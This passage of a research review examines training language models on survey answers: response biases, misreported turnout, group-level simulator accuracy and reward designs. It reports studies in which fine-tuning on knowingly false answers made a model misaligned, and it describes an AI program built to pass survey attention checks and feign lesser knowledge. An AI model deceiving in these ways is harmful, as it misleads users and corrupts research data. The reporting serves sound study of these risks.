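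Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) asked in *Knowingly Wrong*, which used no survey data, whether harmless falsehoods have the same effect. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers divided the answers into five levels. For one mathematics problem whose answer was 108, a mildly wrong solution gave 110, while a worse one, based on a misreading of the question, gave 324. For a trivia question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the wrong answers ranged from Madrid to floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

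They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately and asked it questions unrelated to the training. It gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on the mildest mathematical errors and over 60% of the time after training on the worst. Its general knowledge barely changed, apart from a modest loss after some of the trivia training.

The researchers measured the original model's disbelief in each set of answers by comparing the probability it gave them with the probability it gave the correct ones. The stronger the disbelief, the more misaligned the model became after training. The correlation was above 0.8 in each subject on one set of test questions and above 0.7 on another. The trained models wrote wrong answers when asked directly, but still gave the true answer a higher probability on multiple-choice questions.

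This does not prove that the conflict causes misalignment, because the answers that the model disbelieved more strongly were also more absurd, and training on absurd answers might make it careless or deceptive in general. A further experiment reduced this problem by changing only one fact at a time.

### One false fact, taught in two ways

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues chose 12 facts that the model already knew, such as the result of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and produced three sets of training answers for each. The first set followed the true version. For the second, they instructed a model to answer as if Remain had won and never to admit that this was false. For the third, they described a coherent world in which Remain had won and told the model that it knew this to be true. They deleted these instructions before training, so the trained model saw only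 ordinary questions and answers.

Both false versions taught the model to state the same falsehood, but the coherent story caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. The gap was large for some facts and close to zero for others. The researchers used a probe to measure how much of the original belief remained. A probe is a simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a statement as true. Among the models trained on answers written under instruction, those that kept more of the true belief were more misaligned, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on the two sets of test questions. Most models trained on the coherent story treated the falsehood as truer than the fact.

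Setting popular errors in a coherent story would therefore be a poor solution for an assistant, because it may make the model less misaligned only by making it more thoroughly mistaken.

The wording of the training answers could also have contributed. A simple classifier that counted words could tell the two false versions apart 89% of the time, so they differed in wording as well as in how deeply the model came to believe them. The researchers tested only one fine-tuning method and two model families, and no models that reason step by step before answering.

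Screening the training data would not have revealed the problem. A safety filter flagged at most 2.3% of the answers in any of the false datasets, but 76% of a set of bad medical advice. Popular misconceptions about world poverty or primary schools would look just as harmless.

### Popular errors as the model's own answers

It is unclear how far these findings apply to surveys. Many popular errors are plausible, and the mildest mathematical errors produced little misalignment. Survey training usually adjusts the probabilities of answer letters and leaves some probability on the truth, whereas Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained their model to write false answers with complete confidence. Most opinion questions also have no documented correct answer that training could contradict.

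However, an error that seems reasonable to people can still contradict what a model has learned. Chatbots already outscore the public on Gapminder's questions, so a model might give the public's most common answer a very low probability. If the harm comes from training on answers the model rates as improbable, training on popular errors could become riskier as models become more accurate.

These findings suggest that training a model to give popular errors as its own answers may be riskier than training it to report them as what people say, though nobody has yet tested this on survey data. "Most people choose B" can be true even when B is false, so a model can learn it without contradicting its existing knowledge. Unlike the coherent story, this label doesn't require the model to treat the falsehood as true, though the label may still have no effect.

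An experiment could test this by training copies of one model in four ways, using factual questions that have documented answers but that many people get wrong. The table uses the earlier example, in which people split 25/60/15 across three options and the first is correct.

| Version | Training prompt | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers | The plain question | 25/60/15 |
| Reported answers | "How would people answer this?", then the question | 25/60/15 |
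| Correct answers | The plain question | 100/0/0 |
| Opinions only | Opinion questions with no correct answer | The public's split on each |

All four copies would get the same number of examples and amount of training, with the order of the answers shuffled. The copy trained on correct answers would show any general harm from fine-tuning, and the copy trained on opinions would show the effect of learning to spread probability over answer letters. Researchers would also need to repeat the own-answers and reported-answers versions with written sentences, because training a model only on letters may change it too little outside multiple-choice tests.

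After training, researchers would ask each copy of the model new factual questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measure how often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. They would also check whether it still assigned a high probability to the true answer when it wrote the popular wrong one. Because the hypothesis concerns disbelief, they should compare questions where the original model was nearly certain of the truth with questions where it was unsure.

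To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in misaligned answers from 4% to 8%, researchers would need about 550 independent answers from each version of the model. They would also need several training runs to make sure the difference was not due to a single unusual run.

The hypothesis predicts that the own-answers version will be more misaligned than the reported-answers version, with the largest difference on questions where the original model was most certain. If the two were equally misaligned, and both more so than the controls, the label would not have prevented the misalignment. If all four versions scored similarly on misalignment, ordinary survey errors would appear too mild to cause it, although the own-answers version could still have become less accurate.

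## Errors in survey answers and whether models copy them

People who get a Gapminder question wrong usually report what they believe. Other survey answers don't match what the respondent thinks or did, because the question's wording steered them, they wanted to look good or they weren't paying attention. Training on survey data gives these answers the same weight as honest ones.

### How a recorded answer goes wrong

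Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them, a habit known as acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?*, list several other biases from survey research. People may answer differently if a question says "forbid" instead of "not allow", although the two mean the same. On written questionnaires, they favour answers near the top of the list. If a scale offers both "don't know" and a middle answer, people without an opinion split between the two. Social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that others will approve of, depends more on the topic than on the wording.

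Some respondents hardly read the questions. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, studied 11,114 American adults from an opt-in panel, where anyone can sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 9% reported payments in 2023 from a railway agency that closed in 1920. The share who said undocumented immigrants "should not be allowed to stay in the country legally" was 43% when that was the first of two answers and 34% when it was the second.

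Pew recruits its panel offline by random sampling, which largely keeps out people who answer surveys only for the money. OpinionQA and SubPOP use that panel, so they should contain few answers from such people. A developer who bought cheaper opt-in data would get many more.

Errors can also cancel out. Mercer's survey, taken just after the 2024 presidential election, showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, close to the real result. Removing everyone who failed a trap question, such as the one about the space station, gave Harris a 3-point lead. The sample had too many Harris voters, but careless respondents had hidden this by saying they had voted for Trump, the winner. A model trained on the original total would match the election only because these two errors happened to cancel.

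Non-response causes a different problem, because the total can be wrong even if everyone who answers is truthful. Truthful answers about attitudes can also predict behaviour badly. Someone may sincerely support recycling but seldom do it.

### Reported and verified votes

American states record who voted, so researchers can check whether people who say they voted actually did. Enamorado and Imai (2020), in *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records*, linked two surveys from the 2016 presidential election to a file of more than 180 million registered voters. Actual turnout was about 58.8%. In the American National Election Studies, 76.0% of respondents said they had voted, as did 83.8% in a large opt-in online survey. Of the respondents they matched to a nonvoter in the file, 30% to 40% said they had voted.

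A matrix can describe such errors. Let $t$ be the true share of respondents who did something and $r$ the share who say they did. If a fraction $a$ of those who did it deny it, and a fraction $b$ of those who didn't claim it, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} r\\ 1-r\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-a & b\\ a & 1-b\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} t\\ 1-t\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each column shows how people with the same true answer split between the two reported answers. Suppose 40% of people did something embarrassing, a quarter of them deny it, and nobody falsely claims it. Then $a=0.25$ and $b=0$, and the survey shows 30%. For voting, the errors are mostly false claims. If no voters deny voting and 35% of nonvoters say they voted, a true turnout of 58.8% becomes a reported 73.2%, which accounts for 14 of the 17 points by which the first survey overstated turnout.

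The matrix covers only people who answer, so non-response enters through $t$, which may differ from the population's true share. Researchers disagree about how much of the turnout error each cause explains. Jackman and Spahn (2018), in *Why Does the American National Election Study Overestimate Voter Turnout?*, examined the 2012 face-to-face survey, which overestimated turnout by 13 points. They attributed 6 points to false claims of voting, 4 to non-response, and 3 to the survey itself, because taking part had prompted some people to vote. These people answered truthfully, but the survey had made them less typical of the population.

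The matrix can also differ between groups. Enamorado and Imai found that wealthy, educated and politically interested people were more likely to falsely claim they had voted. Suppose that 60% of both rich and poor people vote, but half of the rich nonvoters and a fifth of the poor ones say they did. The survey will show turnout of 80% among the rich and 68% among the poor, a 12-point difference, even though both groups voted at the same rate. A model trained on answers by group would learn that false difference.

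### Copying the totals

A perfectly trained model reproduces the reported shares, so in the example of the embarrassing question it puts 30% on "yes", although the true share is 40%. Rectification would also correct a model towards 30%.

For the 2016 election, a simulator should predict that 76% of respondents will report voting, but an assistant should put turnout at about 59%.

If researchers know $a$ and $b$, they can repair the target before training:

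$$t=\frac{r-b}{1-a-b}.$$

For the embarrassing question, this gives 0.30/0.75, or 40%. But the result can be sensitive to the error rates. If 30% of nonvoters say they voted, the 76.0% reported turnout in the American National Election Studies implies true turnout of 66%, and if 40% do, it implies 60%. The correction also magnifies sampling error by a factor of $1/(1-a-b)$. If $a+b$ equals 1, the answers don't depend on the truth, so no correction can recover it.

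A model might also copy people's sensitivity to wording, which is separate from copying biased totals. Suppose a developer trains a model only on the version of Mercer's immigration question that produced 43%. If the model still produces 43% when the answer order changes, it has copied a total inflated by answer order but not the tendency that inflated it. Another model's figure might fall from 60% to 51% when the order changes, which would match people's 9-point sensitivity but give the wrong total in both versions.

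Suh et al. and Cao et al. showed that training brings models closer to reported answers on new questions. Together with the mathematics of the training loss, this is good but indirect evidence that trained models copy biased totals. It is indirect because both teams scored their models against other survey answers rather than records of what people did. The evidence on sensitivity to wording is more direct and mostly suggests that models do not copy it.

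### Tests with changed wording

Tjuatja and colleagues took questions from Pew's panel and altered them in ways known to shift human answers, such as by starting a neutral question with "Wouldn't you agree". As a control, they added typos and scrambled letters, which people mostly ignore. This produced 2,578 pairs of questions covering five response biases and three kinds of misspelling. They asked nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families each version 50 times, then checked whether the models' answers shifted in the same direction as people's answers do.

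No model matched people on all five biases, and misspellings significantly changed the answers of every model. The largest Llama 2 base model came closest to the human pattern. Chat versions, which were trained on human preferences, reacted less to the changes that affect people and more to the misspellings. How well a model matched public opinion was a poor predictor of its response biases. Two versions of GPT-3.5 matched Americans' opinions almost equally well but reacted very differently to changes in wording.

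The study compared only the direction of each shift, because the researchers did not ask people the altered questions. Braun also objects that "wouldn't you agree" is ambiguous, because it isn't always clear what a "yes" means. Braun therefore tested five newer models on 37,975 question variants with plainer wording. The questions were about legal texts. For a contract clause, a neutral version offered a choice between "valid" and "void", while others asked "do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

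Braun concludes that in English the models tend to answer "no", whatever it means in context, while people tend to agree. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun's counts for English fit a slightly different explanation better. The table shows how often each model accepted the proposed description, by answering "yes" to "do you agree" or "no" to "do you disagree".

| Model | Accepts, neutral question | Accepts, "do you agree" | Accepts, "do you disagree" |
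|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

All five models answered "yes" to "do you disagree" more than half the time, which is hard to explain by a lean towards "no". Braun compared the number of "no" answers to that question with the number of rejections in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "do you disagree" means accepting the description, so a consistent model would do it as often as it accepts the description in the neutral version. All five did it less often, so they seem to have become more likely to reject the description. That is still the reverse of acquiescence, and the added rejections weren't always mistakes. When Mistral's question changed from neutral to "do you agree", its correct rejections rose by 181% and its wrong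 ones by 42%.

Newer models also differ in their answering habits. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes/no questions such as whether someone who is "probably" going to a party "might" be there. Most models were consistently biased toward one answer, which was "yes" for some and "no" for others.

Models may do better when an experiment changes what people know instead of how a question is phrased. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) used language models to repeat a survey experiment in which people judged the accuracy of information. The models reproduced the direction of several human effects, but the size varied by model.

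None of these four studies trained a model on survey answers, so they can't show whether such training would pass on people's sensitivity to wording. A model has little chance to learn this sensitivity from a dataset with one wording per question. The experiments that Kolluri and colleagues collected are more promising, because different participants read different texts before answering the same question.

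### Socially desirable answers

Models do show one bias that resembles a human one, a tendency to give socially desirable answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models answer a personality questionnaire as invented characters. Because the researchers had set each character's personality profile, they could measure how far the answers departed from it. With ordinary rating scales, all the models shifted substantially towards the more admirable answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) cites earlier research that found a similar bias and described it as human-like.

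A resemblance doesn't prove that the models copied the bias from people. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025), in *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, suggest that the training text may contain survey answers that people had already made more respectable, or that training on human preferences may have rewarded models for sounding agreeable. Comparing base models with their post-trained versions would help decide between these explanations, but Okada and colleagues tested only models trained to follow instructions.

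If a model's bias comes from post-training, training it on survey answers might reduce that bias, but only to the level in the survey. For example, if 40% of people have done something embarrassing but only 30% admit it, the training target would still be 30%.

### Stated beliefs and actions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether training on a small human sample makes a model's actions fit its stated beliefs. They used unpublished data from an experiment in which 929 American adults played robbers choosing between two beaches with buried treasure. A queen, who might be lying, announced where she had installed new security. Participants estimated the chance that it was at either beach or both, then chose to rob one beach or neither, and could earn a bonus depending on the outcome.

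In 24.7% of cases, people robbed the beach they had rated most likely to be protected. Before training, GPT-4.1 did so almost every time and never chose to stay away. The experiment had eight versions, with different announcements and treasure values. Training on a quarter of the participants in one version, about 30 people, more than halved the model's rate. Training on a quarter of the participants in all eight reduced it to 23.8% or 24.4%, depending on how the researchers chose the sample, so the model then made this mistake about as often as people did.

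It did less well at reproducing the original study's conclusions. That study found 13 statistically significant relationships, such as one between beliefs and the choice of beach. The best trained model reproduced 10 of them and added 3 that the human data did not support. Wang and colleagues recommend using such models to try out a study's design, not to replace its participants.

These results come from one experiment and one model. The experiment recorded people's choices directly, without relying on later reports. It shows that a model can learn how people's choices in a game relate to their stated beliefs. It doesn't test whether the model has also learned people's false reports about their lives, so a model that passes could still have wrongly learned that 76% of Americans vote.

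### Answers written by AI

Online surveys now have another source of error, because some of the answers may come from language models. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that fills in surveys on its own, using OpenAI's o4-mini, an invented identity and a record of its earlier answers. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and refused 97.7% of the tasks meant to expose a machine, such as reciting the US Constitution. It also feigned less knowledge when playing less educated people. It named 30% of state capitals correctly as someone who hadn't finished high school, compared with 96% as someone with a postgraduate degree.

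Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 fake answers would have changed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 people on average.

That shows a danger but doesn't measure how common such answers are. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that passing a single survey is much easier than maintaining an account on a panel that checks identities, devices and past behaviour. They also distinguish fully automatic respondents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. One of the five authors works for the panel company Prolific, and another used to advise it.

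Later audits found large differences between platforms. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), a study funded by Prolific flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't check Prolific's detection tool. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first gave their tests to people in person, and 2.4% failed. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, statistically indistinguishable from the in-person rate, and 41% on a service that uses Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting text from elsewhere.

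Partial use of AI is harder to detect and may be more common. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Many online respondents are also dishonest without using AI. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes social networks where people exchange tips on getting into surveys and getting paid for them.

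If a share $c$ of the answers comes from AI, the recorded share becomes

$$r'=(1-c)\,r+c\,m,$$

where $m$ is the share of AI-written answers that say "yes". In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 29.6% of people who described how drone operators should handle their data wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1% of AI-written answers. If 6% of answers came from AI, the survey would show 28.5%, and if 41% did, it would show 22.0%.

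Zhang and colleagues measured an effect of this kind by asking how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, closing about three-quarters of the gap.

A model trained on contaminated answers would partly be copying another model. The usual comparison with survey answers might not reveal this, because the test data could also be contaminated, making the match look better than it is. Westwood's program also never endorsed two statements on a scale measuring a wish for chaos, probably in part because of safety training. Fake respondents could therefore add models' social desirability bias to data meant to come from people.

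### Repairing the target

Official records can correct some survey answers, but most opinions have no record to check against. For the 2024 election, Pew Research Center (2025) counted members of its panel as voters only if they said they had voted and at least one of three commercial voter files confirmed it. This method removes most false claims, but it also counts real voters as nonvoters when Pew can't find them in the files.

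Researchers should use records to correct answers, not to decide whose answers to keep. Mercer tried discarding everyone who couldn't be matched to a voter file, and the data got worse. The share of people who answered "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions rose from 7% to 12%, and the order effect on the immigration question grew from 9 points to 14. About half the sample couldn't be matched because they had declined to give a name and address, and most of them had answered carefully.

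Indirect questioning makes it safer to tell the truth. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means, but the researcher knows the error matrix, because the coin sets $a=0$ and $b=0.5$. If the true share is 40%, then 70% will say "yes", and the formula gives (0.70 − 0.50)/0.50, or 40%. The survey needs about three and a half times as many people for the same precision, and the method fails if people are too embarrassed to say "yes" when the coin lands heads. A developer would have to train on the corrected 40% rather than the raw 70%.

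Okada and colleagues also tested their models indirectly, by asking which of two personality statements that sounded equally admirable better fitted the character. This greatly reduced the bias toward flattering answers and still recovered most of each character's profile.

Pollsters can reduce acquiescence bias by putting a statement to half the sample and its opposite to the other half, and reduce order effects by reversing the order of the answers for half the sample. On Mercer's immigration question, averaging the two orders gives 38.5%. If the 9% whose answers depended on the order had no real opinion, the share among everyone else was 34 out of 91, or 37.4%, so the average is about one point too high. Averaging doesn't reduce social desirability bias, which affects both versions.

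A developer could train on the averaged answers to remove most of the order effect from the target, or keep each version separate so that a simulator can learn how wording changes answers. Researchers could test whether the simulator learned this by giving it new questions in both versions and comparing the size of each shift with the human one. They should also include misspelled versions, because a model that shifts just as much after a typo has not learned a human bias.

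## Whether matching totals also reproduces groups and the spread of opinion

Even if a survey has none of these errors, a model can match its national totals and still be wrong about every group in the country, because overestimates for some groups can cancel out underestimates for others. If group $g$ makes up a share $w_g$ of the population and the model's figure for it is off by $e_g$, the national figure is off by $\sum_g w_g e_g$, which can be zero even when none of the $e_g$ are.

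Suppose a country has two groups of equal size. In group A, 60% support a policy, and in group B, 40% do, so national support is 50%. The table compares the real answers with those of three invented models.

| | Support in A | Support in B | National support | Error in each group | Spread ratio within groups | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% | none | 1 | 4% |
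| Groups too alike | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10 points | 1.02 | 0% |
| Groups too different | 90% | 10% | 50% | 30 points | 0.61 | 64% |
| Groups reversed | 40% | 60% | 50% | 20 points | 1 | 4% |

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by that of human answers, so 1 is a match and 0 means the model always gives the same answer. The last column is the share of total variation in answers that comes from differences between the groups. The model that reverses the groups scores perfectly on both measures, so neither can replace checking each group's figures.

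All three models match the national total. They also match the national spread, because a 50/50 split has the same standard deviation whoever is on each side. National totals alone therefore give a developer no reason to prefer one of these models, so the training needs a target for each group.

### Simulators without survey training

Most simulators rely on a prompt that describes a respondent, without any training on survey answers. Pew Research Center tested simulated respondents of this kind, called "digital twins". *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that they tended to exaggerate differences between groups and to show some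 answers as nearly universal.

A smaller test matched the total more closely but also had large errors for groups. In Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulated figure for approval of Donald Trump was about four points off. The average error was roughly 15 points among Hispanic and Black respondents, and it reached 30 for some small groups. Verasight is a polling firm, so it has a commercial interest in such results.

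Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models play respondents from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. When asked for a probability for each answer, the models came close to the real overall distributions for the American survey. But they overstated how far a person's identity predicts their answers. In one extreme case, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The median excess in the American survey was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. Still, the models made gaps between groups two to four times too wide, and in half the American cases they misidentified the group with the most extreme view. Larger models were no better.

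*Necessary for What?* (2026) reports the opposite error, with models making American groups look more alike than they are. The models reproduced differences in people's circumstances but shrank or reversed differences in attitudes, especially between religious and ethnic groups. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that models changed their answers in response to every demographic detail in the prompt, and that some of these effects did not appear among people.

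*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada on seven topics, including health, crime and politics. Depending on the topic, the models either understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely reproduced which groups differed most. They were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

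Both kinds of error could arise if a model leans towards each group's most common answer. In the extreme case, it gives that answer for everyone in the group. If one group splits 60/40 and the other 40/60, they become 100/0 and 0/100, and a gap of 20 points grows to 100. If the groups split 80/20 and 60/40, the real gap is also 20 points, but both become 100/0 and the gap disappears. Leaning towards common answers would also make some opinions look nearly universal, as Pew found. This cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not reverse the order of two groups.

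Ratto also found that the models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. This can happen when a model exaggerates the difference between groups, as in the invented country, where the average is 10 points off for each group and the exaggerating model is 30 points off. The comparison is a slightly unfair test of a simulator, since there is no survey average for a question that hasn't been asked. For a new question, a developer could instead give every group the model's national estimate. If the model's separate predictions for each group are less accurate than that, what it has learned about the groups is making its predictions worse.

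These results support training on answers by group, as SubPOP does, and its models improved for most groups. The results are also a reason to check, as Suh and colleagues did, that a trained model has not merely moved towards the national average.

### How post-training reduces the spread

In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) measured the spread of opinion within countries at different stages of a model's training. The test used 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from people in twelve countries. For each respondent, the model received a profile of about 60 words covering the person's age, sex, country, religion, broad values and trust in others, and answered with a single number. Ziaei calculated the spread ratio for each question in each country and averaged the results.

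The main comparison used Tulu 3, a family of open models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, because saved versions from each stage of its post-training are available. The Western countries in the table are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. The other countries are Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria.

| Version | Accuracy | Spread ratio, all countries | Western countries | Other countries |
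|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference-trained version, fine-tuned on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

The base model's answers varied somewhat too much everywhere. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers to requests, cut the spread by half and raised accuracy by less than one point. It also created a gap between Western and other countries that the later stages did not remove. Part of the change may come from the prompt, because the base model continued plain text while the others received a chat message. The gap between countries appeared in every post-trained model outside the Qwen 3.5 9B family, and within that family it was never larger than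 0.08.

Fine-tuning on about 100,000 answers to 15 other survey questions then made the model more accurate and its answers less varied. The ratio ranged from 0.70 to 0.87 in the Western countries, but was 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. A researcher relying on this simulator would conclude that Nigerians hardly disagree with each other.

The accuracy of 57.9% is also only 5.3 points higher than the 52.6% achieved by always giving each question's most common answer. That rule beats ten of the eleven models that Ziaei tested without survey training. Giving the most common answer in each country is right 63.2% of the time. Both rules require the survey's results, so they can't replace a simulator, but both have a spread ratio of zero. A simulator can therefore score well on individual accuracy by giving everyone the same answer.

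Asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, the survey-trained model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although Kenyans' average answer was 3.44 on a ten-point scale where 1 means "never". Ziaei thinks the model learned the socially desirable answer. That may be so, but "never" is also the most common answer and was correct in 79% of cases, so training for accuracy alone would produce the same result.

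People with identical short profiles often disagree, which limits what any simulator can do with those profiles. Ziaei estimates that a model giving the best average guess for each profile would therefore have a spread ratio of about 0.31. In Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, the survey-trained model's ratio fell below the corresponding estimate for each country, so it missed even differences that the profiles do predict.

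### Why a higher temperature did not help

Ziaei's main results always use the model's most probable answer, and this alone can remove the spread of opinion. If the survey-trained model had learned the right probabilities, sampling from them would restore it.

Sampling at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's unadjusted probabilities, changed only 3.7% of the answers and raised the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For a smaller model trained in the same way, Qwen 3.5 9B, it changed 7.1% of the answers and raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.65. Neither model's answers moved noticeably closer to the human distributions. After training, both models assigned nearly all the probability to one answer for almost every profile. Ziaei ran this test only on the survey-trained models, so it is unclear how much sampling would increase the spread after instruction tuning alone.

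The loss of spread is more likely to come from direct preference optimisation, the method used for these two models, than from cross-entropy training, as Ziaei suggests. Ziaei says cross-entropy pushes a model towards the average answer, but squared error does that, while cross-entropy is lowest when a model matches the whole distribution. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to favour a person's real answer over another respondent's. The same method helped Kolluri and colleagues to predict individuals but matched distributions less well.

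Suppose people with the same profile split 60/40 between yes and no. The real answer is then "yes" in 60% of the pairs. For a model that starts with even odds, the training loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})}=\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for an answer and $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Ziaei set $\beta$ to 0.05, so the best odds are $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. Actual training stops well short of this, but it pushes a modest majority towards near certainty. In this idealised case, a developer would need a temperature of 20 to get back to 60/40, and Ziaei tried none above 1.

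Ordinary fine-tuning on individual answers lowered the smaller model's ratio only from 0.73 to 0.68, which fits this explanation. A developer who wants a simulator should therefore be wary of training on preference pairs, even when it makes individual predictions more accurate.

Ziaei also tried to restore the spread without further training. Sending 5% of the questions to the untrained Qwen model raised the Tulu model's ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate portion of the test data, though Nigeria's ratio was still only 0.36, up from 0.13. Asking GPT-4o to state a distribution of answers and then sampling from it restored disagreement about wife-beating almost exactly. But it raised GPT-4o's overall ratio from 0.61 to 1.34, and it produced twice the real spread of answers about the importance of family, on which people nearly all agree. More spread is not necessarily an improvement, since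 random answers would also be widely spread.

### Rewarding the answers a model gives too rarely

Reinforcement learning is another way to train a simulator. The model writes several answers, a formula gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. The obvious reward, 1 for matching the respondent's real answer and 0 otherwise, encourages the model to give the most common answer. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a second reward that depends on how often the model has already given each answer.

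They first calculate how each group answered each question, using 12 characteristics such as party, age and religion. During training, the model receives a respondent's full profile and writes eight answers. The researchers add these to a running record of the model's answers for every group the respondent belongs to. In each update, the new answers count for 20% of the record and the old record for 80%. They then pick one of the respondent's groups at random and give each answer $k$ the reward

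$$R_k=p_k-\bar f_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people in the group who chose $k$ and $\bar f_k$ is the model's running share. An answer that the model gives too often loses reward, and one it gives too rarely gains some. For answers on a scale, the formula compares running totals along the scale, so an answer also earns reward for moving the model's distribution in the right direction.

Finally, Ma and colleagues add 1 if the answer matches the respondent's own and a small bonus for the correct format. They rescale the eight rewards relative to their average before adjusting the model. The table shows a worked example for an invented question with three unordered answers, leaving out the format bonus.

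| Answer | Share of the group | Model's running share | Distribution reward | Total if the person chose A | Total if the person chose B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 70% | −0.20 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| B | 30% | 25% | +0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| C | 20% | 5% | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The person's real answer still receives the highest reward, which helps explain why the method need not reduce accuracy. The distribution reward mainly changes the rewards for wrong answers relative to each other. For example, when the model answers A for someone who chose B, it now receives a penalty instead of no reward.

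Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 174 OpinionQA questions and tested it on the same questions with new respondents and on 65 new questions. They measured divergence with the Jensen-Shannon formula, without the square root, and averaged it over groups. To measure group structure, they subtracted the overall share for each answer from each group's share, for people and for the model, and correlated the two sets of differences. A correlation of 1 means the model's groups differ from the public in the right directions, though the differences may be much too large or too small.

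| Method | Accuracy, familiar questions | Divergence, familiar | Group correlation, familiar | Accuracy, new questions | Divergence, new | Group correlation, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall split for everyone | 46.4% | 0.007 | 0.00 | 51.3% | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Untrained model | 39.9% | 0.169 | 0.218 | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| Forward KL training | 47.2% | 0.008 | 0.077 | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.062 |
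| Accuracy reward only | 51.6% | 0.104 | 0.301 | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.310 |
| Accuracy and distribution rewards | 52.4% | 0.068 | 0.329 | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.328 |

Adding the distribution reward cut the divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions and 14.6% on new ones, and accuracy stayed about the same. The group correlation rose slightly, but it rose in all three training runs. The accuracy reward and the fine-tuning before it had already produced most of the improvement in group structure over the untrained model.

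In one example, the question was how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Among real respondents, 52% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans answered "a great deal". The model trained only for accuracy reversed the order, with 46% for Democrats and 50% for Republicans. With the distribution reward, the figures were 51% and 25%. Ma and colleagues chose this example themselves, and it uses answers from 33 Democrats and 31 Republicans in the test data.

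### Low divergence without group differences

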